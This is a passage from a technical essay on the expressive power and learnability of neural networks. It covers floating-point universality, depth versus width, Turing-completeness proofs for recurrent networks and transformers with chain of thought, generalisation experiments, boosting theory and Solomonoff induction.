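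More surprisingly, this works even with the identity activation, which leaves its input unchanged. Over the real numbers, such a network can compute only linear functions plus a constant. But on a computer, each addition and multiplication involves rounding, which isn't linear, and a network can use the rounding errors to compute nonlinear functions. Conversely, some activations are universal over the real numbers but not on a computer. Hwang and colleagues describe one that is constant across the range of numbers the computer can represent and changes only outside it.

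In *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders*, Park, Hwang and colleagues (2026) identified a necessary condition for universality, which is that for every two different inputs, a unit in the first layer must be able to give different outputs. Correctly rounded cosine does not meet this condition in several number formats. Rounding can make the result of a long sum depend on the order in which the hardware adds the numbers, but ReLU, sigmoid and many other common activations are universal whatever the order. In *On Expressive Power of Quantized Neural Networks under Fixed-Point Arithmetic*, Park, Park and Hwang (2024) found that, in networks with low-precision numbers, weights of −1 and 1 are enough for universality with the common activations.

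These results answer the objection that universal approximation holds only for ideal networks. But universality over a finite set of inputs is a weak property, since a lookup table has it too. A single 32-bit input between −1 and 1 has about two billion possible values, and a network that reproduces an arbitrary function of it must in effect store an answer for each. The results also show how much the activation threshold for universality depends on assuming exact arithmetic, because networks with the identity activation are universal in floating-point arithmetic but not in exact arithmetic.

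Trained networks usually still work well when their weights are rounded. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning*, Wolfram trained a network with about 100 parameters to reproduce a simple function, then restricted its weights to discrete levels. The network still worked when the levels were fairly coarse.

### How many units it takes

Cybenko proved only that suitable networks exist, and suspected that most problems would require "astronomical numbers of terms". The main reason is the curse of dimensionality. A grid with ten cells along each side has ten cells for one input, ten billion for ten inputs and $10^{100}$ for a hundred. Mukherjee and Talukdar describe a general construction in which the number of units grows in proportion to the number of cells. A cleverer construction would not remove the problem for every function, because a function can rise or dip independently in each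 cell, and the weights have to encode which it does.

Some functions escape the curse. Andrew Barron proved in 1993 that if a function has a finite value of a certain quantity $C$, a network with one hidden layer and $m+1$ sigmoidal units can achieve

$$\text{mean squared error} \le \frac{4r^2C^2}{m}$$

on a ball of radius $r$. To calculate $C$, one writes the function as a mixture of waves and adds up their frequencies, each weighted by the strength of the wave. If $r = 1$ and $C = 5$, about 10,000 units are enough for a typical error of 0.1, and 40,000 for an error of 0.05. The number of inputs does not appear in the formula, but it can still matter, because $C$ may be enormous for a function with fine detail in many directions.

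Extra layers can also save units. The "tent" function rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1. Three ReLU units in two layers compute it:

$$\tau(x) = R(2R(x) - 4R(x - \tfrac12))$$

Applying the tent to its own output gives two peaks, because the first tent's output covers the whole interval twice. Each further application doubles the peaks, so twenty tents in a row use 60 units and produce 524,288 peaks. A network with one input and one hidden layer of ReLU units can bend at most once per unit, so it needs more than a million units to stay within 0.5 of the same curve.

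Matus Telgarsky proved a more general result in 2016. For every $k$, there is a ReLU network with about $2k^3$ layers and $3k^3$ units that no ReLU network with at most $k$ layers and $2^k$ units can match to within an average error of 1/64. Depth can therefore exponentially reduce the number of units a network needs, even though shallow networks are universal. But the proof uses functions that oscillate extremely fast, so it does not show that depth reduces the number this much on ordinary tasks.

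### Finding the weights

Hornik and colleagues argued that if a network fails in an application, the cause must be inadequate learning, too few units or the lack of a definite relationship between input and output. That is correct, but these three causes include nearly everything that can go wrong in practice.

Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1988 that even a very small network can be hard to train. Deciding whether a network with two hidden threshold units and one output unit can fit a given set of examples is NP-complete, so no efficient algorithm can do this in every case unless P = NP. Larger networks can make fitting easier. Hornik and colleagues showed that $n$ hidden units can match any $n$ distinct examples exactly, but a network that fits its examples exactly may still give wrong outputs for new inputs.

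Matthew Colbrook, Vegard Antun and Anders Hansen proved in 2022 that, for problems such as reconstructing an image from measurements, some networks exist that no training algorithm can produce. For any number of digits $K$ greater than 2, there are well-behaved problems for which an accurate and stable network exists, but no algorithm can find one correct to $K$ digits with probability above one half, however much data it has. For the same problems, an algorithm can reach $K-1$ digits only with an unlimited supply of data, and $K-2$ digits with a fixed number of examples. Like the proof that training is NP-complete, this result concerns specially chosen problems, and training often works well on others.

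Image recognition illustrates the gap between proving that a network exists and training one. A classifier is robust if small changes to an image do not change its answer. Hwang and colleagues proved that for any robust classifier, some network gives the same answers and has robustness that a simple method can verify. But they report that on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the best provably robust networks score below 63 per cent, while ordinary ones score over 99 per cent. If an accurate robust classifier exists for these images, limits on what networks can express cannot explain the shortfall.

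### Outside the region, and other universal methods

The theorem guarantees nothing outside the region it covers. The five-unit network for $x^2$ is accurate to within 0.01 between 0 and 1, but beyond 1 it continues in a straight line. At $x = 10$ it gives 17.2 instead of 100, and at $x = -10$ it gives 0. Adding units would not fix this, because any ReLU network with one input has a finite number of bends and is straight beyond the outermost ones. Two networks can agree almost perfectly inside the region and differ by any amount outside it.

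Many older methods are universal in the same sense. Weierstrass's theorem proves this for polynomials. Splines, which join short polynomial pieces, are universal too, and a ReLU network with one input and one hidden layer is a spline made of straight lines. Even the nearest-neighbour method, which stores examples and returns the answer for the closest one, can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region if the examples are accurate and close enough together.

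Universal approximation does not by itself explain the success of neural networks, because polynomials have the same power and have never had comparable success with images or language. Hornik and colleagues therefore went too far when they concluded that the networks' successes were "not just flukes" but reflected this power. Universality rules out one possible reason for failure, but any explanation of why neural networks do better than polynomials must depend on how the networks are trained and what kinds of functions occur in practice. Wolfram writes that, at a fundamental level, nobody really knows why neural networks work.

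## Recurrent networks and transformers

Recurrent networks and transformers avoid the limits that keep feed-forward networks from being Turing-complete. A recurrent network feeds its units' outputs back in as inputs at the next step, so it can read an input of any length and run for as long as necessary. A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, can write symbols and then read them back. The computational power of either kind depends on how precisely it stores numbers, how much it can remember and how long it may run.

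### A stack in a single number

Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, studied recurrent networks with a very simple activation. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the other units' latest outputs and any external input, then applies

$$\sigma(z) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } z < 0 \\ z & \text{if } 0 \le z \le 1 \\ 1 & \text{if } z > 1 \end{cases}$$

If all the weights are integers, every unit outputs either 0 or 1. A network of $N$ units then has at most $2^N$ states, so it is a finite automaton. If the weights can be fractions, a unit can output any fraction between 0 and 1, and the digits of that fraction can hold an unlimited amount of data.

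Siegelmann and Sontag use those digits to store a stack. They write the number in base 4, with the top item first, and use the digit 1 for a stored 0 and the digit 3 for a stored 1. An empty stack is 0. A stack that reads 1, 0, 1 from the top is therefore 0.313 in base 4, which is 55/64. If $q$ is the stored number and $b$ is the item to add or remove, the stack operations are:

| Operation | Formula |
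|---|---|
| Read the top item | $\sigma(4q - 2)$ |
| Check whether the stack holds anything | $\sigma(4q)$ |
| Add $b$ to the top | $(q + 2b + 1)/4$ |
| Remove $b$ from the top | $4q - 2b - 1$ |

For 55/64, $4q - 2$ is about 1.44, which $\sigma$ cuts to 1, so the top item is 1. Removing it leaves 7/16, or 0.13 in base 4, which encodes the stack 0, 1.

Ordinary binary would not work here because no fixed unit could always distinguish a stack with 1 on top from a stack with 0 on top. The two could be as close as 0.1000 and 0.0111, and longer stacks can be closer still. With only the digits 1 and 3, a number with 0 on top is always below 1/2 and a number with 1 on top is always at least 3/4.

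Two stacks are enough to simulate a Turing machine. The network must also choose which operation to perform, which seems to require multiplying the stack by a control signal. Jordan Pollack, who had designed an earlier universal network, conjectured that such multiplications were necessary. Siegelmann and Sontag avoided them. If $c$ is 1 when the network should remove the top item and 0 when it should leave the stack alone, the new value is

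$$\sigma(4q - 2b + 3c - 4) + \sigma(q - c)$$

When $c$ is 0, the first term is zero and the second is $q$. When $c$ is 1, the second term is zero and the first removes the item.

A network of 1,058 units built this way can simulate a universal Turing machine in time proportional to the machine's own running time. Their first proof, in *Turing computability with neural nets* (1991), used a network of just under 100,000 units that was exponentially slower because it stored numbers as tallies.

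No algorithm can always tell whether a given unit in such a network will ever output 0. The question is decidable for units that can output only 0 or 1, because the network then has finitely many states. It also appears to be decidable for purely linear units, although that depends on an unproved conjecture. The activation $\sigma$ in effect combines the two. Siegelmann and Sontag remark on this difference in decidability, which is a good example of a jump.

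But the network's memory depends entirely on the numerical precision of its units. Each item on a stack takes two more binary digits, so a standard 64-bit floating-point number has room for about 26 items. If each of $N$ units stores $p$ binary digits, the network has at most $2^{Np}$ states, so for any fixed $p$ it is a finite automaton. Adding memory requires increasing the precision of every unit that holds a stack.

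### Weights with infinitely many digits

A real-valued weight can have infinitely many digits that follow no rule. Those digits could, for example, list the answers to every case of the halting problem, and a network could read them one at a time as it reads a stack. In *Analog computation via neural networks* (1994), Siegelmann and Sontag showed that networks with real weights have unlimited computational power given exponential time. In polynomial time, their power is limited but still exceeds that of Turing machines.

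The limit in polynomial time is the class P/poly, which contains the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time with the help of an "advice" string. This string is the same for all inputs up to a given length and grows only polynomially with that length. The advice need not be computable, so P/poly includes some undecidable problems.

Balcázar, Gavaldà and Siegelmann (1997), in *Computational Power of Neural Networks*, found infinitely many levels of computational power between networks with rational weights and networks with real weights. In a run of $T$ steps, the number of leading digits of each weight that can affect the result is proportional to $T$. If a fast program can generate those digits from a much shorter string, the network gains no more from the weight than it would from the shorter string. Rational weights hold a fixed amount of information, so networks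 that use them solve the problems in P in polynomial time, while weights whose digits cannot be compressed extend this to P/poly. Between the two, letting the amount of information grow at different rates, such as the logarithm of $T$, gives an infinite series of classes, each strictly larger than the last. Cabessa and Strozecki (2023), in *Refined Kolmogorov Complexity of Analog, Evolving and Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks*, recovered and refined this hierarchy, and also analysed networks whose weights change over time or that make random choices with real-valued probabilities.

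If such networks could exist, Turing machines would not be the highest level of universality, contrary to Deutsch's view. But the networks' extra power comes from answers already stored in their weights, much as an encoder can cheat by writing out a computation in advance. Nobody knows how to set a weight to a value that contains these answers, and the slightest disturbance would destroy all but its first few digits.

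### Noise

Maass and Orponen, in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, studied these networks when random noise alters their state at every step. They proved that a network that must still give the right answer with a fixed probability above one half can recognise only regular languages, the sets of strings that finite automata can recognise. This holds however small the noise is, provided it meets a mild smoothness condition, and even if the network has real weights and unlimited time. Roughly speaking, noise blurs nearby states together, so the network can reliably distinguish only finitely many.

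Conversely, for every regular language there is a network that recognises it without error, provided that the noise never exceeds some small limit. Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve, is usually small but has no upper limit. Maass and Sontag, in *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets*, showed that with Gaussian noise a network's answer can depend only on the last few symbols, apart from a finite list of short exceptions. Such a network can recognise the strings that end with 0 but not those that begin with 0, because recognising the latter would require it to remember one binary digit indefinitely.

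The proof relies on noise having, at each step, at least some small probability $c$ of putting the network into a state that does not depend on its past. The influence of earlier symbols is therefore multiplied by at most $1-c$ at each step. If $c$ is 1 per cent and the network has to be right at least 75 per cent of the time, nothing before the last 69 symbols can affect its answer.

These theorems are strong evidence for Deutsch's view that jumps to universality need digital error correction. Siegelmann and Sontag's network stores more data by using ever finer digits, which noise wipes out. A Turing machine uses more tape instead, and never has to distinguish more than a few symbols on any square. Physical squares are noisy too, but engineers can protect them by storing extra copies. A network with a fixed number of units cannot keep adding copies.

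### Why a single pass is shallow

A transformer stores its working data in text. It reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each as a list of numbers. In each layer, a step called attention lets every position gather information from the positions up to and including its own:

$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

Here $v_j$ is the information at position $j$, and the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ add up to 1 and are larger for positions that better match a query computed at position $i$. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model outputs one token, adds it to the text and starts again.

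A transformer layer processes every position at the same time. This suits parallel hardware, but it means that a model with 50 layers performs only 50 steps in sequence per pass, whether the text has ten tokens or ten thousand. Complexity theorists compare such a pass to TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and polynomially many gates. The gates allowed are NOT, and AND, OR and majority with any number of inputs. The overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results place transformers within TC⁰ when they answer immediately.

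Circuits of this kind can add, multiply, sort and count. They can check that a string has as many 0s as 1s, which no finite automaton can do. But most researchers believe that these circuits cannot simulate every finite automaton. For example, a finite automaton with 120 states, one for each arrangement, can track the positions of five cups as somebody repeatedly swaps pairs of them. Nobody has found a way to do this with a fixed number of parallel layers. If there were one, TC⁰ would equal NC¹, a class that contains it, and few researchers expect that. If the two classes do differ, a single pass and a finite automaton can each solve problems that the other cannot.

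### How the power grows with the chain of thought

A transformer can get more sequential steps by writing a chain of thought, which is intermediate text that it produces and then reads before it answers. For the cups, it could write down the new arrangement after every swap, so that each token requires only the previous arrangement and the next swap. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, determined how the power of a transformer depends on the length of this text for an input of $n$ tokens:

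| Intermediate tokens | What transformers can do |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to $\log n$ | At most problems that need only logarithmic memory |
| Proportional to $n$ | All regular languages, and everything a Turing machine can do in linear time |
| Proportional to $n^2$ | Also whether one point in a network of one-way links can be reached from another |
| Any polynomial in $n$ | Exactly the polynomial-time problems, P |

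The results for linear and longer chains come from simulating a Turing machine with one token per step. Each token records the new state, the symbol written and the direction the head moved. The transformer never writes out the tape, so to find the symbol under the head, it adds up the moves so far to get the head's position, then uses attention to find the most recent token that records a write at that position. If there isn't one, the square still holds its original symbol.

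Attention computes averages instead of sums, which makes it hard to recognise when the head returns to a square. If the head is on square 3 after 10 tokens and again after 20, attention gives 3/10 the first time and 3/20 the second. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with normalisation, a standard operation that rescales a vector to a fixed length. Attention can also supply 1/10 and 1/20. The pairs (3/10, 1/10) and (3/20, 1/20) point in the same direction, so rescaling makes them identical. Pairs for different squares point in different directions, so they remain distinct.

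For chains of $t(n)$ tokens, where $t(n)$ is at least $n$, the general result is

$$\text{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \text{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \widetilde{\text{TIME}}(t(n)^2)$$

The left side is the set of problems a Turing machine can solve in $t(n)$ steps, the middle is the set transformers can solve with $t(n)$ intermediate tokens, and the tilde means that logarithmic factors are ignored. The first inclusion assumes a slightly more general form of normalisation than usual, and attention that ignores everything except the best matches, but the second needs neither assumption. In both, the precision of the numbers can grow with the logarithm of the text's length.

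Allowing a transformer to read its own output is a small change to the design, but if the text can be any length, it produces a jump from TC⁰ to Turing-completeness. If the length is limited, the transformer's power grows gradually with the limit. Merrill and Sabharwal's bounds and the time hierarchy theorem together imply, without any unproved conjecture, that chains of length $n^3$ solve some problems that chains of length $n$ cannot, and similar gaps continue indefinitely. The nearest thing to a threshold is between logarithmic and linear chains. Merrill and Sabharwal know of no concrete reasoning problem for which logarithmic chains help, whereas transformers with linear chains can recognize every regular language. However, the claim that a single pass cannot recognize some of those languages rests on an unproved conjecture.

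The scale also depends on where the extra steps happen. In a looped transformer, the same layers run several times over the whole text before the model outputs anything. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites proofs that loops can do everything a deterministic chain of thought of the same length can, and strictly more when the number of repeats is logarithmic. One reason is that a loop updates every position at once, while a chain of thought adds one token at a time.

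### What the Turing-completeness proofs assume

Since 2019, researchers have published proofs that transformers are Turing-complete. Each proof assumes that at least one resource can grow without limit, and the newer proofs differ mainly in which resource they leave unbounded.

Most of them construct a separate transformer for each Turing machine. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) instead proves that one transformer of finite size can compute every computable function, given a suitable prompt for each. This transformer is a universal machine in Turing's sense, with the prompt as its program, and it is nearly as efficient as transformers of unlimited size. However, the proof uses weights constructed for this purpose, so it does not show that prompts can make a trained language model compute anything computable.

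*Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) gives another proof, which keeps both the number of parameters and the precision fixed. It treats the context window, the stretch of text that the model can read at once, as a queue. The model reads old symbols at the front and writes new ones at the back. The window must be as long as the memory the Turing machine uses, but it need not hold a record of every step. If the window may grow as any polynomial in the length of the input, the model can solve exactly the problems that can be solved with polynomial memory.

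Many of the older proofs use hard attention, which gives weight only to the best matches. Real transformers use softmax, which gives every token some weight. Softmax can approximate hard attention if the best match scores far above the rest, but in the older constructions the gap shrinks as the text gets longer. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, keep the gap wide by writing positions in binary and using only the values −1, 0 and 1 inside the model. This requires the number of layers and their width to grow with the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from a million steps to a trillion roughly doubles both. They calculate that a common 16-bit number format is precise enough for texts of up to about $10^{38}$ tokens, while some earlier constructions can fail on short texts even with 32 bits.

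They also analyse a version in which the model occasionally replaces its chain of thought with a summary and continues from there. The size of the model then depends on how much memory the computation needs rather than how long it takes. The table compares these proofs with a 2026 proof by Jiang and colleagues, the only one Brösamle and Eckstein know of that uses softmax and a completely fixed model. That construction takes exponentially many tokens.

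| Proof | Size of model | Precision | Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and Sabharwal | Fixed | Logarithm of steps | Proportional to steps |
| *Ask, and it shall be given* | Fixed, and the same for all functions | Logarithm of text length | Whole text |
| *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* | Fixed | Fixed | Proportional to memory |
| Jiang and colleagues | Fixed | Proportional to steps | Exponential in steps |
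| Brösamle and Eckstein, full chain | Grows with logarithm of steps | Logarithm of the logarithm of steps | Proportional to steps |
| Brösamle and Eckstein, with summaries | Grows with logarithm of memory | Logarithm of the logarithm of memory | Proportional to memory |

Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, object that none of this makes a deployed model Turing-complete. Such a model has a fixed window and fixed precision. A proof that lets either of them grow is about a family of models, one for each length of input, and resembles a proof about a family of circuits. They accept that these results usefully measure resources, but argue that the power of a fixed model depends mainly on what the surrounding software does when the text outgrows the window:

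| What the software does | Power of the whole system |
|---|---|
| Replaces older text with a short summary | At most a finite automaton |
| Removes one token from the front of a queue and adds one at the back | Linear bounded automaton |
| Removes one token and adds up to two | Turing machine |
| Lets the model read and write an external memory | Turing machine |

The second and third rows contain another jump. A queue that loses one token and gains one at every step can never grow, so the system has only as much memory as its input takes up. If the queue can gain two tokens in a step, the system's memory has no limit. Dale Schuurmans and colleagues proved in 2024 that such a system is Turing-complete even when it reads only two tokens at a time, though their proof concerns an abstract rule for producing tokens rather than a transformer specifically.

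One can reply to Cui and colleagues that every physical computer is also a finite automaton. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a window of a million tokens can have $10^{5{,}000{,}000}$ different contents, so calling a transformer a finite automaton rules out very little in practice. People usually defend calling computers universal by pointing out that an owner can add memory, but this defence applies to transformers only if the same model still works on longer texts.

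Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, argue that it eventually will not. They study a standard softmax transformer that can attend to everything written so far. With fixed precision, the numbers that mark positions start to repeat, and very small attention weights round to zero. Beyond some length, the model cannot give the right answer to every sum of the form 1 + 1 + 1 and so on, even with a chain of thought. With unlimited precision, a different problem arises, because softmax with fixed weights spreads attention ever more thinly. For a text of $n$ tokens and a model with $L$ layers, changing one token before the last alters the output by at most

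$$C\,\frac{(\ln n)^{L-1}}{n}$$

where $C$ depends only on the model. In arithmetic, one changed digit often changes the answer. If the model must prefer the right token to every other by some fixed margin, it will therefore fail once the text is long enough.

However, the text may have to be very long. With two layers and $C = 1$, the bound is 0.007 for a thousand tokens and 0.000014 for a million. With 50 layers, it falls below 1 only when the text reaches about $10^{120}$ tokens, so the theorem sets no practical limit on deep models.

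Qiao and colleagues also prove that a transformer becomes Turing-complete as part of an agent, a system that runs it in a loop with a memory and simple tools. A Turing machine is a finite automaton attached to a tape, so the transformer only has to act as the automaton. Cui and colleagues point out that if the agent's software can run arbitrary programs, the system is Turing-complete whatever the transformer does. Schuurmans had already tested a real model in this role in 2023. He connected a large language model to an external memory and reported that it could perform every single-step operation of a Turing-complete language.

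### What trained networks learn

Merrill and Sabharwal note that the limits they proved also apply to trained transformers, but that the abilities they proved may not be learnable. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, tested what networks do learn by training 20,910 models on 15 tasks. They grouped the tasks by the type of machine needed to solve them: a finite automaton for regular tasks, a stack for context-free tasks and a linear bounded automaton for context-sensitive tasks. The models trained on strings of up to 40 symbols and were tested on strings of up to 500, so to succeed they had to learn a rule that still works on longer inputs.

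Plain recurrent networks and transformers failed to generalise on the non-regular tasks. LSTMs, recurrent networks with special memory cells, managed regular tasks and tasks that need a counter. Only networks with an added stack or tape generalised on context-free and context-sensitive tasks. In some cases, more data and training time did not help, even though the models fitted their training examples perfectly.

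In theory, a plain recurrent network with rational weights is Turing-complete. The trained networks did no better than finite automata, as one would expect from the theorems about noise and fixed precision. Training evidently did not find anything like Siegelmann and Sontag's base-4 stacks. The experiment only partly supports the idea that the right kind of memory brings a sudden change, because adding a tape did not make every task learnable.

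The transformers did worse than their expressivity would allow. Circuits in TC⁰ can decide whether a string has an odd number of 1s, which is a regular task, but the transformers performed close to chance on longer strings. They had to answer without a chain of thought, so the experiment did not test the step-by-step method that lets transformers simulate automata.

Later work has shown that some of these failures came from how transformers represent positions. Training on sequences of up to 40 symbols does not teach a model how to handle position 41. In 2023, Anian Ruoss and colleagues trained transformers with position numbers drawn at random from a much larger range, which raised accuracy on the same 15 tasks by 12 per cent on average. In 2024, Sean McLeish and colleagues marked each digit with its place within its number. Their models trained on sums of numbers with up to 20 digits and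 reached 99 per cent accuracy on 100-digit numbers. The same year, Yongchao Zhou and colleagues got transformers to add numbers 2.5 times longer than those in training, but success varied widely with the random starting weights and the order of the training examples.

The ranking of tasks by automata therefore predicts the behaviour of recurrent networks better than that of transformers. Delétang and colleagues class addition as context-sensitive, yet transformers can learn to do it far beyond their training lengths, while the regular task of telling odd from even remains hard for them in a single pass. In 2025, Xinting Huang and colleagues proposed testing instead whether a task has a program in a small language designed to match what attention does easily, such as counting and comparing. This test predicted their experimental results well.

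To test chains of thought directly, Brösamle and Eckstein trained small transformers to imitate a standard search method on Sudoku puzzles. Models that regularly summarised their progress, and so kept their context short, reliably solved very hard puzzles. Models of the same size that kept the whole chain failed once it passed a certain length. Making these models larger clearly improved their performance on long chains, as their theorem suggests. The older proofs suggest increasing precision instead, but moving from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference.

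## Boosting, Solomonoff induction and the theory of universal learners

The trained networks in the last section fell well short of what their designs could compute. Learning theory studies such gaps by working out what a learning procedure is certain to learn from a given amount of data and computation. It has no theorem that every learner must be either narrow or universal. The nearest result is boosting, which turns a learner that is slightly better than guessing into one that is almost always right.

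### Weak and strong learners

Much of the theory uses the PAC ("probably approximately correct") model of learning, which Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984. Examples arrive at random from an unknown distribution, and an unknown function from a known class labels each one yes or no. The learner outputs a hypothesis, a rule for labelling further examples from the same distribution. With high probability, a *strong learner* gets the error as low as desired. A *weak learner* only has to do slightly better than the 50 per cent error of guessing. Both must succeed for every function in the class and every distribution.

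Michael Kearns and Valiant asked whether a class could have an efficient weak learner but no efficient strong one. *The Strength of Weak Learnability* (Schapire, 1990) proved that any class with an efficient weak learner also has an efficient strong one. If one efficient algorithm is right 51 per cent of the time on every distribution, another efficient algorithm can be right 99.9 per cent of the time.

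Running the weak learner several times and taking a majority vote would not be enough, because it might return the same hypothesis each time. Schapire's method changes the distribution between runs:

1. It trains a hypothesis $h_1$ on the original distribution.
2. It trains $h_2$ on a mixture in which $h_1$ is right exactly half the time, so $h_1$ no longer has any advantage.
3. It trains $h_3$ only on examples where $h_1$ and $h_2$ disagree, then combines all three by majority vote.

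If each hypothesis has an error of at most $a$ on its own distribution, the vote has an error of at most $3a^2 - 2a^3$, the same as if the three hypotheses made mistakes independently. An error of 45 per cent falls to 42.5 per cent. Applying the method to its own output seven more times reduces the error to 38.9, 33.6, 26.3, 17.1, 7.7, 1.7 and then 0.09 per cent, using up to 6,561 weak hypotheses.

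### AdaBoost

In 1995 Yoav Freund and Schapire introduced a more practical algorithm, AdaBoost, which Schapire (1999), in *A Brief Introduction to Boosting*, explains. It starts by giving each of $m$ training examples a weight of $1/m$. In each round $t$:

1. The weak learner produces a hypothesis $h_t$ from the weighted examples.
2. AdaBoost adds up the weights of the examples that $h_t$ gets wrong. This total is the error $\varepsilon_t$.
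3. It gives $h_t$ a vote of $\alpha_t = \tfrac12 \ln\frac{1-\varepsilon_t}{\varepsilon_t}$, so more accurate hypotheses count for more.
4. It multiplies the weight of each wrongly labelled example by $e^{\alpha_t}$ and of each correctly labelled one by $e^{-\alpha_t}$, then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

After $T$ rounds, the hypotheses label new examples by weighted vote. Suppose there are ten training examples and the first hypothesis gets three wrong, so its error is 0.3 and its vote has a weight of about 0.42. The weight of each example it got wrong rises from 1/10 to 1/6, and the weight of each of the other seven falls to 1/14. The three examples now have half the total weight, so the first hypothesis does no better than guessing under the new weights, and the weak learner must find a different hypothesis.

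In step 4, before rescaling, the total weight shrinks by a factor of $2\sqrt{\varepsilon_t(1-\varepsilon_t)}$, which is 0.917 in this case. For any example that the final vote gets wrong, the increases over all the rounds at least cancel the decreases. Without rescaling, its weight would therefore end no lower than $1/m$. So the fraction of such examples cannot exceed the product of the shrinking factors. If every hypothesis has an error of at most $\tfrac12 - \gamma$, this gives

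$$\text{training error} \le \prod_{t=1}^{T} 2\sqrt{\varepsilon_t(1-\varepsilon_t)} \le e^{-2\gamma^2 T}$$

With 55 per cent accuracy in every round, $\gamma$ is 0.05 and the bound reaches 1 per cent after about 921 rounds. With 51 per cent accuracy, it takes about 23,000 rounds. With 1,000 training examples and 55 per cent accuracy, the bound falls below 1/1,000 after 1,382 rounds, so the vote must then label every training example correctly.

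Low error on new examples also requires enough data. *Boosting and the Expressive Power of Simple Weak Learners* reports that, in the worst case, the best methods need a number of examples proportional to $1/\gamma^2$, so a weak learner with 51 per cent accuracy needs about 25 times as many as one with 55 per cent. *AdaBoost is not an Optimal Weak to Strong Learner* (2023) proves that AdaBoost can need more, by at least a logarithmic factor. In practice, AdaBoost often does better than the theory first suggested. Schapire describes an experiment on recognising letters in which the error on new examples kept falling after the training error reached zero. But AdaBoost is sensitive to noise, because it keeps raising the weight of mislabelled examples.

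### What boosting assumes

Boosting has a sharp threshold at 50 per cent accuracy, with no intermediate kind of learnability above it. However, the threshold is in accuracy, not breadth, so a boosted learner for one class of functions still learns only that class. AdaBoost's guarantee also improves gradually from round to round.

The assumption about the weak learner is also much stronger than it sounds. A learner that handles easy examples perfectly and guesses on hard ones is right 75 per cent of the time on an equal mixture. Once AdaBoost has moved most of the weight to the hard examples, the learner is barely better than guessing, and boosting stalls. *Tight Generalization Bound for AdaBoost* (2026) notes that the weak learner only has to beat guessing on reweightings of the training set, but these include ones that leave only the hardest examples.

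With two labels, every guarantee is either trivial or enough for strong learning, but with more labels some guarantees fall in between. For example, a learner that sorts pictures of cats, dogs and cars might recognise cars but be unable to tell cats from dogs. It can be right at least half the time on every distribution, well above the one third that guessing would give, but boosting can't teach it to separate cats from dogs. In 2024 Marco Bressan and colleagues worked out which guarantees imply strong learning. *Generalized Adaptive Boosting and the Geometry of Mistakes* (2026) proves that one algorithm can boost every guarantee of a broad type that implies strong learning, even if the weak learner's guarantee isn't known in advance.

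The equivalence of weak and strong learning can also fail if the distribution is fixed. Take the monotone functions, whose output never falls when an input rises, and suppose that all patterns of $n$ binary inputs are equally likely. Blum, Burch and Langford (1998), in *On Learning Monotone Boolean Functions*, give a very simple weak learner. It estimates how often the function outputs 1. If the answer is clearly more or less than half the time, it always predicts the commoner output. Otherwise it predicts 1 whenever most of the inputs are 1. Its error is at most

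$$\frac12 - \frac{0.04}{\sqrt n}$$

For 100 inputs, this guarantees an error of at most 49.6 per cent. The learner uses only the labels in its examples, not the inputs.

Blum and colleagues also prove that little improvement is possible. With polynomially many examples, no algorithm can guarantee an advantage over guessing of larger order than $(\log n)/\sqrt n$, even with unlimited computing time and the ability to choose its own examples. The proof uses functions that output 1 when at least one of many randomly chosen groups of inputs is all 1s. The learner can test only a small fraction of the possible groups. In a typical new pattern, many untested groups are all 1s, so the learner can predict the label only slightly better than by guessing.

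Boosting does not help because the weak learner's small advantage depends on the uniform distribution and disappears once the weights shift. Some narrower classes are easier to learn. O'Donnell and Servedio's *Learning Monotone Decision Trees in Polynomial Time* shows how to learn monotone functions to any fixed accuracy if a small tree of yes-or-no questions can represent them. The hard functions in the 1998 proof can require enormous circuits, which might limit their practical relevance. However, *Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Monotone Functions* (Dachman-Soled, Lee and colleagues, 2009) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some monotone functions with polynomial-size circuits are also hard to learn.

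Boosting can work even when the distribution is fixed. *Distribution-Specific Agnostic Boosting* (2009) changes the labels between rounds rather than the distribution. The weak learner must then work even when no function in the class fits the labels exactly. The monotone learner's guarantee does not cover this case, because it assumes that the labels come from a monotone function.

### Solomonoff induction

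Ray Solomonoff described a learner with a much broader guarantee in 1964. It predicts the next symbol of a sequence by considering every program that could have produced the symbols so far, and gives shorter programs more weight. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, define the weight of a binary string $x$ as

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p) = x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

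The sum is over every program $p$ that makes a universal machine $U$ produce output beginning with $x$ by the time $U$ has read all of $p$, and $\ell(p)$ is the length of $p$ in bits. Equivalently, $M(x)$ is the probability that $U$'s output begins with $x$ when its program is generated by coin tosses. The predicted probability that 1 follows $x$ is $M(x1)/M(x)$.

Suppose the sequence so far is 01010101, and only two programs fit it. One is 20 bits long and alternates forever, while the other is 30 bits long and prints only 1s after the eighth symbol. The shorter program has $2^{10}$ times the weight of the longer one, so Solomonoff induction gives odds of 1,024 to 1 that the next symbol is 0.

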